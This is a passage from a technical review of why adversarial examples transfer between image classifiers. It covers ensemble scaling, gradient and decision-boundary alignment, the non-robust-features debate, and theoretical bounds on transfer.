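Every doubling of the ensemble thus adds the same number of percentage points. The slope α depends on the target's architecture, and C also depends on details such as the target label. The fit is rough, with a mean squared error of 0.0023 to 0.0040, or a typical miss of about five or six points. With few surrogates, results varied widely depending on which networks were chosen. The line must also flatten before it reaches 100%. In untargeted attacks, the researchers had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to keep success below that limit.

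The researchers also prove that, if the surrogates are random draws from the same population as the target, the excess loss from using only T of them shrinks in proportion to 1/T. This gives a reason to expect improvement as T grows, but not a logarithmic law. They acknowledge that the random-draw assumption does not hold in their experiment, because the networks are public models trained on the same data.

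The law appeared only with optimisers that handle conflict between gradients. If T gradients of equal length are at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine of 1/√T with each. For 30 surrogates the cosine is 0.18, so a step along the average is less than a fifth as effective against each network as an equally long step along that network's own gradient. With plain momentum, the average gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew, and success rose more slowly.

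CWA, the basis of their main attack, deals with this by minimising

(1/T) Σᵢ [ L(fᵢ(pᵢ), t) + ½(x − pᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − pᵢ) ]

where pᵢ is the point near x at which surrogate i's loss is lowest, and Hᵢ describes how sharply that loss curves. The second term is small if the losses are flat or if the surrogates' best points lie close together, so CWA looks for images with both properties. This may also explain its poor showing in the benchmark. Four gradients conflict much less than 30, which leaves less for CWA to correct.

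Here too, transforming the image raised success beyond the gain from using more surrogates. When the attack also randomly altered the image's frequencies, targeted success for the label "car" rose from 44% to 65% on a Swin v2 transformer and from 52% to 58% on ConvNeXt.

More surrogates also helped in other experiments, which tested smaller ranges. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compared four, six and eight surrogates, including both convolutional networks and transformers. Average success over 17 targets rose with each increase for every attack tested. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) found the same for targeted attacks that combine 4, 10 or 20 surrogates with queries.

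### Why targeted transfer is harder

A targeted attack has to move the image into the region of one particular label, and the surrogate's region for that label must overlap with the target's.

Liu and colleagues (2016) mapped the labels that five networks assigned to images on a plane through one photograph. One axis of the plane was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere on the plane. A targeted attack confined to the plane could not reach any of the other labels. A one-step method such as FGSM searches only a single line, so it usually misses the target label even on the surrogate.

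An iterative attack can find a region where the surrogate gives the target label, but other networks often do not give that label there. When Liu and colleagues made targeted images from one surrogate, the surrogate gave the target label every time, while other networks gave it for at most 4% of images. Making larger changes to the images did not help. On a plane through an image made with four surrogates, the excluded network also had a region for the target label, but it was much smaller than the surrogates' regions. Using four surrogates raised targeted success on the excluded network to between 38% and 46% for the ResNets, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. Each excluded ResNet had two close relatives among the surrogates, which probably helped. The changes had a root-mean-square size of about 30 brightness steps, almost double the maximum under a 16/255 limit.

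The same images had some effect on Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and labels the researchers did not know. Of 100 targeted images made with four surrogates, 76 received labels unrelated to the original picture, but only 18 received labels close to the intended one. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the counts were 57 and 2. The researchers judged by eye whether labels were related, so the counts are approximate.

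Later methods have narrowed the gap considerably. In the benchmark, targeted attacks run for 300 steps instead of ten, with the same perturbation limit of 16/255. The rows below also use the same ResNet-50 surrogate, and the last column gives results for an adversarially trained model.

| Method | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted | Adversarially trained, targeted |
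|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | 94.1% | 4.2% | 52.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% | 0.2% |

L2T has the best average of all the targeted attacks tested, although it is not specifically a targeted method. The methods designed for targeted attacks have noticeably lower averages. Everywhere Attack tiles the input with small local regions so that the target class's features appear all over the image, and it reaches 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on ViT. Clean feature mixup reaches 54.2% and 21.6%. It blends the features of ordinary images into those of the adversarial image during the attack, which discourages reliance on the surrogate's exact features. An attack that simply raises the target class's raw score reaches 22.8% and 2.4%.

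BFA's collapse suggests that targeted transfer requires evidence for the chosen label. Suppressing the features that support the true label is enough to cause some error, but it does not create that evidence. Even on the surrogate, BFA produces the chosen label on only 24.8% of images. BSR and DeCoWA have a different problem, since both reach 100% on the surrogate but transfer poorly. A plain ensemble also overfits in targeted attacks, succeeding on 99.7% of images on ResNet-50 but on none on ViT.

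Adversarial training almost completely stops targeted transfer in these tests. Every attack except OPS scores at most 0.3% on the adversarially trained model. OPS has a listed rate of 45.2%, far above its 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. It would be surprising for an attack to work better on an adversarially trained network than on an undefended one, and 45.2% is close to the share of images that this model mislabels under most untargeted attacks. The test may have counted any wrong label as a success in that case, so the figure needs confirmation.

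## What it means for decision boundaries to correlate

Papers often explain transfer by saying that different networks have similar or aligned decision boundaries. This can mean that the networks misclassify the same images, that their gradients point in similar directions, that their boundaries lie close together, or that they give the same wrong labels. The table gives a measure for each claim and its expected value if models A and B have nothing in common.

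| Claim | Measure | Value for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| A and B err on the same images | Share of the adversarial images fooling A that also fool B | B's error rate under random noise of the same size |
| Their gradients align | Cosine between the gradients at the same image | About 1/√d in size, for d pixel values |
| Their boundaries lie close together | Gap between the two boundaries along a given direction from the image | No fixed value, so compare the gap with the distance from the image to A's boundary |
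| They give the same wrong label | Share of identical labels among the images that both mislabel | The rate at which their usual wrong labels would coincide by chance |

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measures shared errors only on images that both models classified correctly before the attack. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also includes clean errors, which are mistakes on unaltered images.

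Equal accuracy does not guarantee any of the four. Two models that are each 90% accurate may misclassify the same images or entirely different ones. Even two training runs of the same network can disagree on individual test images. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Sarwate, 2023) calls this churn.

Each claim can also hold without the others. Suppose an image has two pixels, the attacker changes their values by a and b, and model A misclassifies the image when a > 1.

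- If B errs when a > 10, the gradients align perfectly, but the change (4, 0) fools only A.
- If B errs when a + 10b > 1, both boundaries lie at distance 1 along the direction (1, 0), but the cosine between the gradients is only 0.1.
- If B errs when b > 1, the gradients are at right angles, but the change (2, 2) fools both models and may get the same wrong label from both.
- If B errs exactly when A does, but A answers "cat" and B answers "dog", they share every error and no wrong label.

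### How much alignment transfer needs

With flat boundaries, the required alignment follows from a short calculation. Let a and b now be vectors of length 1 perpendicular to the boundaries of A and B, and let both boundaries lie at distance 1 from the image. An attacker who knows only A takes a step of length s along a. The step moves the image s · cos θ towards B's boundary, where θ is the angle between a and b, so it crosses that boundary if

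cos θ ≥ 1/s

A step of length 4 therefore transfers if the cosine is at least 0.25, that is, if the angle is at most 75.5 degrees. If all entries of both vectors have the same size, a cosine of 0.25 means that 62.5% of their signs agree. The minimum cosine is 0.91 for a step of length 1.1 and 0.05 for a step of length 20.

Two random directions in the 268,203 dimensions of an Inception v3 image typically have a cosine of about 0.002. If two models were unrelated, an adversarial step computed on one would therefore have to be some 500 times the distance to the other's boundary to cross it. Transfer requires far more alignment than chance provides, but the directions can be far from identical, and a larger perturbation budget reduces the alignment needed.

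The distance to B's boundary matters as much as the angle. If that distance is D instead of 1, the cosine must be at least D/s. An attack can therefore fail to transfer because the target's boundary is far away, even if the target's gradient is well aligned with the surrogate's.

Two models can share a weakness even when an attack fails to transfer between them. An attacker who knew both models could move along a + b, which crosses both boundaries after a distance of √(2/(1 + cos θ)). When a and b are at right angles, this is only 41% farther than it takes to fool one model. This limits how much a defender can gain from misaligned gradients. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trains networks to have misaligned gradients and tests them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with adversarial images made on surrogate models.

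Tramèr and colleagues built a data set on which adversarial examples made for either of two accurate models do not fool the other, even though some small changes fool both. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and adversarial examples with perturbations of ℓ2 norm 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and equal signs in 7s. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and tell the digits apart by the sign of the product. Small changes still fooled each model, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other any longer. Combining the perturbations made for each model fooled both.

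A theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) also concerns whether a common weakness exists, not whether an attacker can find it. For data generated from random inputs, the theorem guarantees that some share of images have a perturbation that fools two classifiers at once. If the classifiers disagree on a share δ of the data, the guaranteed share is 2δ lower than for a single classifier. This reduction is small for two models that are 99% accurate. But the ResNet-50 and VGG-16 that Liu and colleagues tested on ImageNet were 72.5% and 68.3% accurate, so they could disagree on up to 59% of images, and the theorem guarantees nothing once two models disagree on half.

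### Gradients and boundaries on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks on the same 100 images. The average cosine was 0.03 to 0.04 between the three ResNets and 0.01 to 0.02 for every other pair. The gradients are almost orthogonal, as they say, but the cosines are still well above chance. For networks that take 224 by 224 pixel images, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.003 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, so an average over 100 images would be close to 0.0003.

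If the boundaries were flat and equally distant, a cosine of 0.02 would require a step 50 times the distance to the boundary. In practice, a much smaller step was usually enough. Liu and colleagues took one straight step along a network's gradient, with a root-mean-square size of about 23.5 brightness levels, and the other networks mislabelled 75% to 93% of the images. This step was only about 15 to 19 times as large as the changes of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness levels that had fooled the source network on every image. Those smaller changes fooled the other networks on at most 16% of images.

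Real boundaries are evidently not flat, and an ImageNet classifier has many of them, since an untargeted attack succeeds by reaching any of 999 wrong labels. Random noise about as large as the long gradient step also caused errors on 14% to 33% of images, which a single flat boundary could not explain.

Gradients at the original image may also understate how closely the models agree farther from it. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) found that the gradients of different ImageNet models are more similar at points on the decision boundary than at the original image. Its attack averages gradients over several boundary points, which raised the success rate by 5.6% on ordinary convolutional networks and by 14.9% on defended ones.

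Liu and colleagues mapped how five networks classify points on a plane through one photograph, of an anemone fish. One axis of the plane followed VGG-16's gradient and the other followed a random direction. The region with the correct label had a similar outline in all five networks and was narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. They conclude that the networks' decision boundaries align very well.

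Two models' decision boundaries can nearly coincide in the plot even when their gradients are nearly perpendicular, because the plot shows only two of about 150,000 dimensions. The boundaries can tilt in different directions outside that plane. The plot illustrates the claim for one photograph and one plane, but it doesn't show how general the claim is.

The plot also suggests why small changes transfer badly. VGG-16's region for the correct label contained a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked, so an image inside the hole fools only VGG-16.

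A longer step usually helps, but not always. On one image, ResNet-152 was wrong over four separate ranges of step length along VGG-16's gradient and right between them. For each of the 100 images, some step along VGG-16's gradient fooled both networks, but the largest step needed had a root-mean-square size of about 81 brightness levels.

### Shared directions and distances on small data sets

Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular directions lead to an error, since models with many such directions are more likely to have some in common. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D, a step of ℓ2 length ε reaches it when the cosine between the step and the gradient is at least D/ε. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/D)² of them can reach the boundary, or 16 if D is 1 and ε is 4. Their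 method constructs this many directions and tests each one on the real networks.

The test used MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 5, which is about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. The last column shows how often a random mixture of the directions fooled each network.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the source, target |
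|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99%, 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80%, 63% |

The paper's abstract describes an adversarial space of about 25 dimensions, which fits the fully connected pair. In these networks, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The convolutional pair, which is closer in design to most ImageNet classifiers, shared only about two directions.

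The same paper measured distances between boundaries on MNIST and on DREBIN, a set of benign and malicious Android programs. It compared logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. The researchers moved from each test input in three directions until the label changed: towards the nearest example of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random point that the model assigned to another class. For most pairs of models and most directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. The main exception was when the support vector machine was the source model, because its boundary lay much further from the others in adversarial directions.

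For two neural networks on MNIST, the source model's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap between it and the target model's boundary averaged 0.32, so a step of about 1.96 is typically enough to cross both. If both boundaries were flat and equally far from the image, this would imply a cosine of about 0.84. The cosines measured on ImageNet were 0.01 to 0.04, so strong alignment on handwritten digits is weak evidence of alignment on photographs.

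Adversarially training the target widened the average gap to 0.63, but the total of 2.27 was still well below the budget of 5. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this training barely moves the boundary. That conclusion fits their MNIST network but not the adversarially trained ImageNet model that resisted most transfer attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

These distances show why the attacker should go well past the surrogate's boundary. In another MNIST test by Tramèr and colleagues, attacks transferred 95% of the time with a full gradient step, but 17% of the time when they looked for errors only within the region where the source network is exactly linear. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends solely on where the two boundaries lie relative to the adversarial example. For a finished image this is true almost by definition, since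 the image fools the target if it lies beyond the target's boundary. It doesn't explain why separately trained models would have boundaries close to each other.

### Agreement between natural images

Boundaries can also agree or differ in the large regions between ordinary photographs, far outside any perturbation budget. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues measured this agreement on CIFAR-10 in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). They took 500 random sets of three training images, drew a plane through each set, and compared the labels that two networks gave to 2,500 points on each plane. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that both networks labeled the same.

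With standard training, two runs of the same design agreed on 83.7% of points for ResNet-18, 80.9% for VGG-19, 75.1% for a small vision transformer and 66.5% for MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches without convolution or attention. Agreement by chance would be well above 10%, because accurate networks agree near the three photographs.

Convolutional networks of different designs had similar decision regions, with or without shortcut connections. The transformer, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed substantially from the convolutional networks and from one another. On a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, for instance, the transformer and MLP-Mixer consistently had a region labelled "automobile" that the convolutional networks lacked.

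Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the transformer make similar predictions on test images but draw very different boundaries. Their accuracy figures weaken this contrast. ResNet-18 classified 95.3% of test images correctly and the transformer 75.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 19.8% of them. Some of the difference in boundaries may therefore come from the transformer's lower accuracy rather than its design.

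Even the convolutional networks may disagree with other designs on images far from real photographs. Each network gave nearly the same answer for all images of random pixels, but the answers differed between networks. A DenseNet classified the images as birds, while the transformer classified them as frogs or automobiles.

### Transfer within and between families

Transfer between two models can be stronger in one direction than in the other. In the ImageNet experiments of Liu and colleagues, untargeted images made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, but images with about the same distortion made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. Alignment alone can't explain this difference, because the cosine that measures it is the same in both directions. GoogLeNet was probably easier to fool with any change, since its error rate under random noise of similar size was 33%,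 compared with 17% for ResNet-152.

In that test, adversarial images also transferred no better between networks of the same family. Images made on one ResNet fooled the other two ResNets 77% to 87% of the time, and VGG-16 and GoogLeNet 79% to 89% of the time. The ResNets' gradients were more alike, but the changes to the images were large enough to fool most networks.

The difference between convolutional and transformer targets is clear at the smaller ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The table averages their untargeted success rates for images made on a ResNet-50 without queries. The convolutional targets are VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3, and the transformers are ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. GRA is a later gradient method.

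| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Variance tuning | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| GRA | 83.3% | 63.0% |

A transfer rate reflects the attack as well as the similarity of the models. Against the same networks, iterated FGSM fools the convolutional targets 2.4 times as often as the transformers, while GRA fools them only 1.3 times as often. The two families also overlap in how easily they are fooled. With variance tuning, Visformer (54.5%) and Swin (53.5%) were nearly as easy to fool as Inception v3 (57.3%), while ViT was much harder (31.9%).

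*Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* attributes the greater robustness of transformers to a longer distance from the image to the boundary along natural directions. By the rule for flat boundaries, a longer distance reduces transfer even if the angle stays the same, so lower transfer to transformers need not mean that their boundaries point in different directions.

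The pattern also holds for larger changes. Gupta and colleagues painted strokes over about 2% of each image's area and tested the images on other models. Related convolutional networks were moderately vulnerable to each other's images, and transfer between convolutional networks and transformers was lower. The researchers counted an image only if the strokes changed the target's prediction, so errors the target already made on the unaltered images do not explain the difference.

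### The same mistake or a different one

Two models that misclassify the same image may still give it different labels. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many ImageNet studies count any wrong label as a success and do not examine which classes the models predict for adversarial examples.

Liu and colleagues checked whether networks fooled by the same image give it the same wrong label, using untargeted adversarial images made on VGG-16 with three different attacks. Among images that both networks mislabelled, pairs of ResNets gave the same wrong label 24% to 43% of the time, compared with 13% to 23% for the other pairs. The ResNets thus agreed on the wrong label more often than other pairs did, even though adversarial images did not transfer especially well between them.

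Some wrong labels are far more common than others, so two networks would agree by chance more often than the 0.1% expected from 999 equally likely labels. In one of the three tests, VGG-16 labeled 15% of the images "jigsaw puzzle", ResNet-50 12% and GoogLeNet 7%. If VGG-16 and ResNet-50 had chosen their wrong labels independently, they would have matched on one of their five most common labels for about 2% of images. They actually gave the same wrong label to 23% of the images that fooled both, so most of their agreement depends on the particular image. Still, they gave different wrong labels to more than three quarters of these images.

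Models also agree less the further an image moves from the original. In the anemone fish plot, all three ResNets first switched to "orange" along VGG-16's gradient, but further out even the ResNets gave different labels from each other.

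## Why decision boundaries correlate across architectures

Images that fool one ImageNet network often fool others, even though the networks' gradients at the original image are almost perpendicular. An explanation of transfer has to fit both facts. Proposed explanations include the near-linear behaviour of networks, patterns in the training data, the smoothness of the surrogate, and the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. Several of these can be true together. For example, patterns in the data may determine which directions networks share, while near-linearity makes small changes along those directions add up.

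### Near-linear behaviour and similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues assume that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. They also assume that networks respond almost linearly to small changes in an image, because designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. They suggest that every network therefore resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, changing an image along the shared weights should raise the loss in all the networks. To fool a network, the change only has to be large enough and have a positive inner product with the network's loss gradient, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Different networks should also give these examples the same wrong labels.

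To test the last prediction, they made adversarial examples on a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. They then classified the examples with two simpler models: a softmax classifier, which is linear apart from the step that turns scores into probabilities, and an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points. On examples that both the maxout network and the softmax classifier got wrong, the two gave the same label 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the maxout and RBF networks was 54.3%. The paper doesn't state the data set or budget for this test, but its similar tests use MNIST and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25.

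Linearity does not easily explain the RBF network's figure, because this model is not linear and yet agrees far more often than chance would suggest among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that it has a strong linear component. The agreement could also come from the digits themselves, since almost any classifier is more likely to classify a distorted 4 as a 9 than as a 0. In that case, only the softmax classifier's extra 30 points support the linearity explanation. They acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

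A second test used twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.25, the ensemble misclassified 91.1% of untargeted adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those made against a single member. The other eleven networks therefore corrected very little.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the first premise. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region where the same units stay active. The paper counts the regions along the straight path from an image to its FGSM version and finds many of them, more than along a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the premise, in which both images lie in one region. But the count does not measure how much the slope changes at each border, and a function with many slight bends can still be nearly linear.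 Transfer requires only that the loss rises overall along the path.

The gradients of ImageNet networks are a more serious problem for the second premise. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part that all networks share and a part of its own, at right angles to the other networks' parts. The cosine between two gradients is then the fraction of squared length in the shared part. Pairs measured on ImageNet typically have a cosine of 0.02, so the shared part makes up only 2% of the squared length. If that part reflects a shared linear classifier, the classifier accounts for little of what each network does near an image.

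Even so, the common part has a cosine of √0.02, or 0.14, with every network's gradient, some 50 times the typical value for a random direction. An attacker can bring it out by averaging over k surrogates. For a pairwise cosine c, the average gradient's cosine with a further network's gradient is

kc / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

With c = 0.02, this rises from 0.02 for one surrogate to 0.039 for four and 0.11 for 64. The model fits the success of large ensembles, but it does not explain where the common part comes from.

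### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the common part to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

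It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change that the attacker may make:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values, and its class shifts them all up or all down by 0.01. Each value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shift is too small to see, but averaging all the values reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.005, so the sign of the average gives the right class about 98% of the time. An attacker can reverse the sign by moving every value 0.02 in the opposite direction.

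Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such patterns wherever they help. Two networks trained on the same kind of data will probably learn many of the same ones, and a change that reverses a shared pattern will fool both. If this is right, adversarial changes should contain real information about the class they imitate, and a new network should be able to learn from it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

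1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new label for each training image. In one version the label is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every bird becomes a "cat".
3. Run targeted PGD against the ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make it give the new label.
4. Save the changed image with the new label.
5. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

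Spread evenly, the budget allows each pixel value to change by about two brightness steps, so a bird still looks like a bird. A repeat of the experiment used an ℓ2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones. The table gives the new network's accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
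| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is the stricter test because the visible content of each image points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from shapes and colours would call birds "cats" and score close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label on 43.7% of test images and the shifted label on only 16.2%. When the changes came from an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label on 5.8% and the shifted label on 65.5%.

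The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes. If the test images follow the same proportions, a network could score 58% by predicting "dog" every time.

A further experiment linked these patterns to transfer. The researchers trained five network designs on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 when given ordinary training instead. The same held for targeted attacks. The explanation predicts this result, but five designs are a small sample, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for reasons unrelated to the data.

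Ilyas and colleagues also challenge linearity as a sufficient cause, pointing out that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. They built a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, a network trained on this set classified 48.2% of images correctly, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the original images. Both networks had conventional designs and training methods, so the data must contribute to the vulnerability.

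### Replies to the relabelling experiment

The adversarial changes might contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only features that provably withstand small changes. With random labels it reached 23.5% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so leakage of visible features explains part of that result. With next-class labels, a stricter test, it reached 6.8%, which shows no sign of leakage. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may account for a larger part of the random-label result than this comparison suggests.

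Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses another explanation, distillation, in which the new network may copy the old one from enough examples of its answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and the rest of the original team reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It could copy features, but they would not help it classify natural images unless they were useful for that task.

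Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not transfer. The attack starts with a ResNet-18, f, to be fooled and ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different random starting weights. For an image with true label y and target label t, it uses PGD to

minimise L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes f towards the target label, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true label. Nakkiran then tested the images on a freshly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack, and repeated the relabelling experiment with next-class labels. The table gives the results for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

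| Attack and budget | Fools f | Fools a new network | Relabelled training: correct labels | Relabelled training: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

An attacker can therefore fool one network through weaknesses that others lack, and a new network trained on the resulting images learns nothing useful about the target class. This is also evidence against simple distillation as an explanation. Like the PGD images, Nakkiran's images carry the labels that f gave them, but the network trained on them did not learn to classify natural images as f does.

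Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They see the result as support for their account of transfer, since networks also learn nothing useful from the examples that don't transfer. It does support their account, but the way the examples are constructed somewhat overstates how much. The construction's second term strengthens the evidence for the true label, and the relabelled data then attach that evidence to the next class. This alone would steer a new network towards shifted labels.

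The PGD rows also weaken one part of the original result. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the new network's predictions matched the visible content more often than the hidden patterns (40.4% to 23.7%), whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse by a clear margin. Which kind of feature has more influence seems to depend on the budget, the norm or the network.

Nakkiran also gives an example in which a network is vulnerable even though the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones when 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands ℓ∞ changes of 0.9. When a ResNet-18 is trained until it fits 99.9% of the labels, an ℓ∞ change of 0.01 is enough to change its prediction on almost every test image, because its decision boundary bends around the mislabeled training images. Wrong labels differ between training sets, so weaknesses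 of this kind would probably transfer poorly between networks trained on separate samples.

The formal definition of non-robust features remains a weak point. Nakkiran argues that for every robust feature there is a non-robust function that agrees with it on all natural images. If so, every data set has non-robust features, and one learns nothing about a data set from the fact that it has them unless one also specifies which functions networks tend to learn.

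### Gradient size, alignment and the stability of the surrogate

The data account leaves open why some surrogates work better than others trained on the same images. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approach this by treating the target's loss as linear near the image. If gₛ and gₜ are the gradients of the surrogate and the target, the best ℓ2 step on the surrogate is ε · gₛ/‖gₛ‖, and it raises the target's loss by

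ε · ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩/‖gₛ‖ = ε · ‖gₜ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. A white-box attacker would achieve ε · ‖gₜ‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. With a budget of 2, a target gradient of length 3 and a cosine of 0.2, the transfer attack raises the loss by 1.2 and the white-box attack by 6.

The length ‖gₜ‖ depends only on the target, while the cosine between the two gradients depends on both models. Targets with large gradients should therefore be easy to fool from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when one retrains it on fresh samples of the same data. If the loss surface changes a lot from sample to sample, a peak that the attacker finds on the surrogate may not exist on the target.

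Their tests covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. The digit test used 8s and 9s, with ℓ2 budgets up to 5, and they trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images. They compared models with strong and weak regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training. For each type of model, the simpler, strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. Simpler models usually made better surrogates because their loss varied less. Attacks also transferred more often when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's.

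*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) supports the role of stability with a different method. It trains a surrogate to agree more closely with another model, which makes the surrogate's attacks transfer better. After this training, the surrogate's gradients were smaller on ordinary, noisy and attacked images, with the largest drop on attacked ones. The loss was therefore smoother over a wide area, even though the attack was plain PGD, which does not search for flat regions.

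These quantities describe when an attack transfers, but they do not explain why separately trained networks have aligned gradients. Shared features could therefore still account for the alignment. Gradient size and loss variance are comparable only between models of the same type, so they cannot be used to rank a transformer against a convolutional network. The linear formula also underestimates how often long steps transfer on ImageNet.

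### A bound that combines smoothness with gradient similarity

Perpendicular gradients do not guarantee that two models have different weaknesses. Two boundaries can zigzag around the same line, with their edges at right angles to each other, and remain close everywhere. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks that do not share weaknesses, rules this out by assuming smooth losses. A loss is β-smooth if moving the image a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr. For a targeted attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε, the paper proves that

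Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the average losses of models F and G on ordinary images, and B is the largest gradient length. S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the target label before the attack. Transfer means that both models label the original correctly and give the changed image the target label.

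The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the best alignment a single step can have with both gradients. Suppose the average losses are 0.1 each, ℓ_min is 4 and εB is 1. If βε² is 0.2, the bound is 11.1% for parallel gradients and 9.6% for perpendicular ones. If βε² is 1.5, the bounds rise to 40% and 25%. In this example, smoothness affects the bound more than the angle does.

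The bound guarantees less than it may seem to:

- S is the largest cosine over all images and labels, so a low average, like those measured on ImageNet, is not enough.
- ReLU networks do not satisfy the smoothness condition for any finite β.
- The paper takes ℓ_min over all inputs. An accurate model has almost no loss on real photographs of the target class, so the denominator would be negative and the bound would not apply. One has to restrict it to images of other classes.

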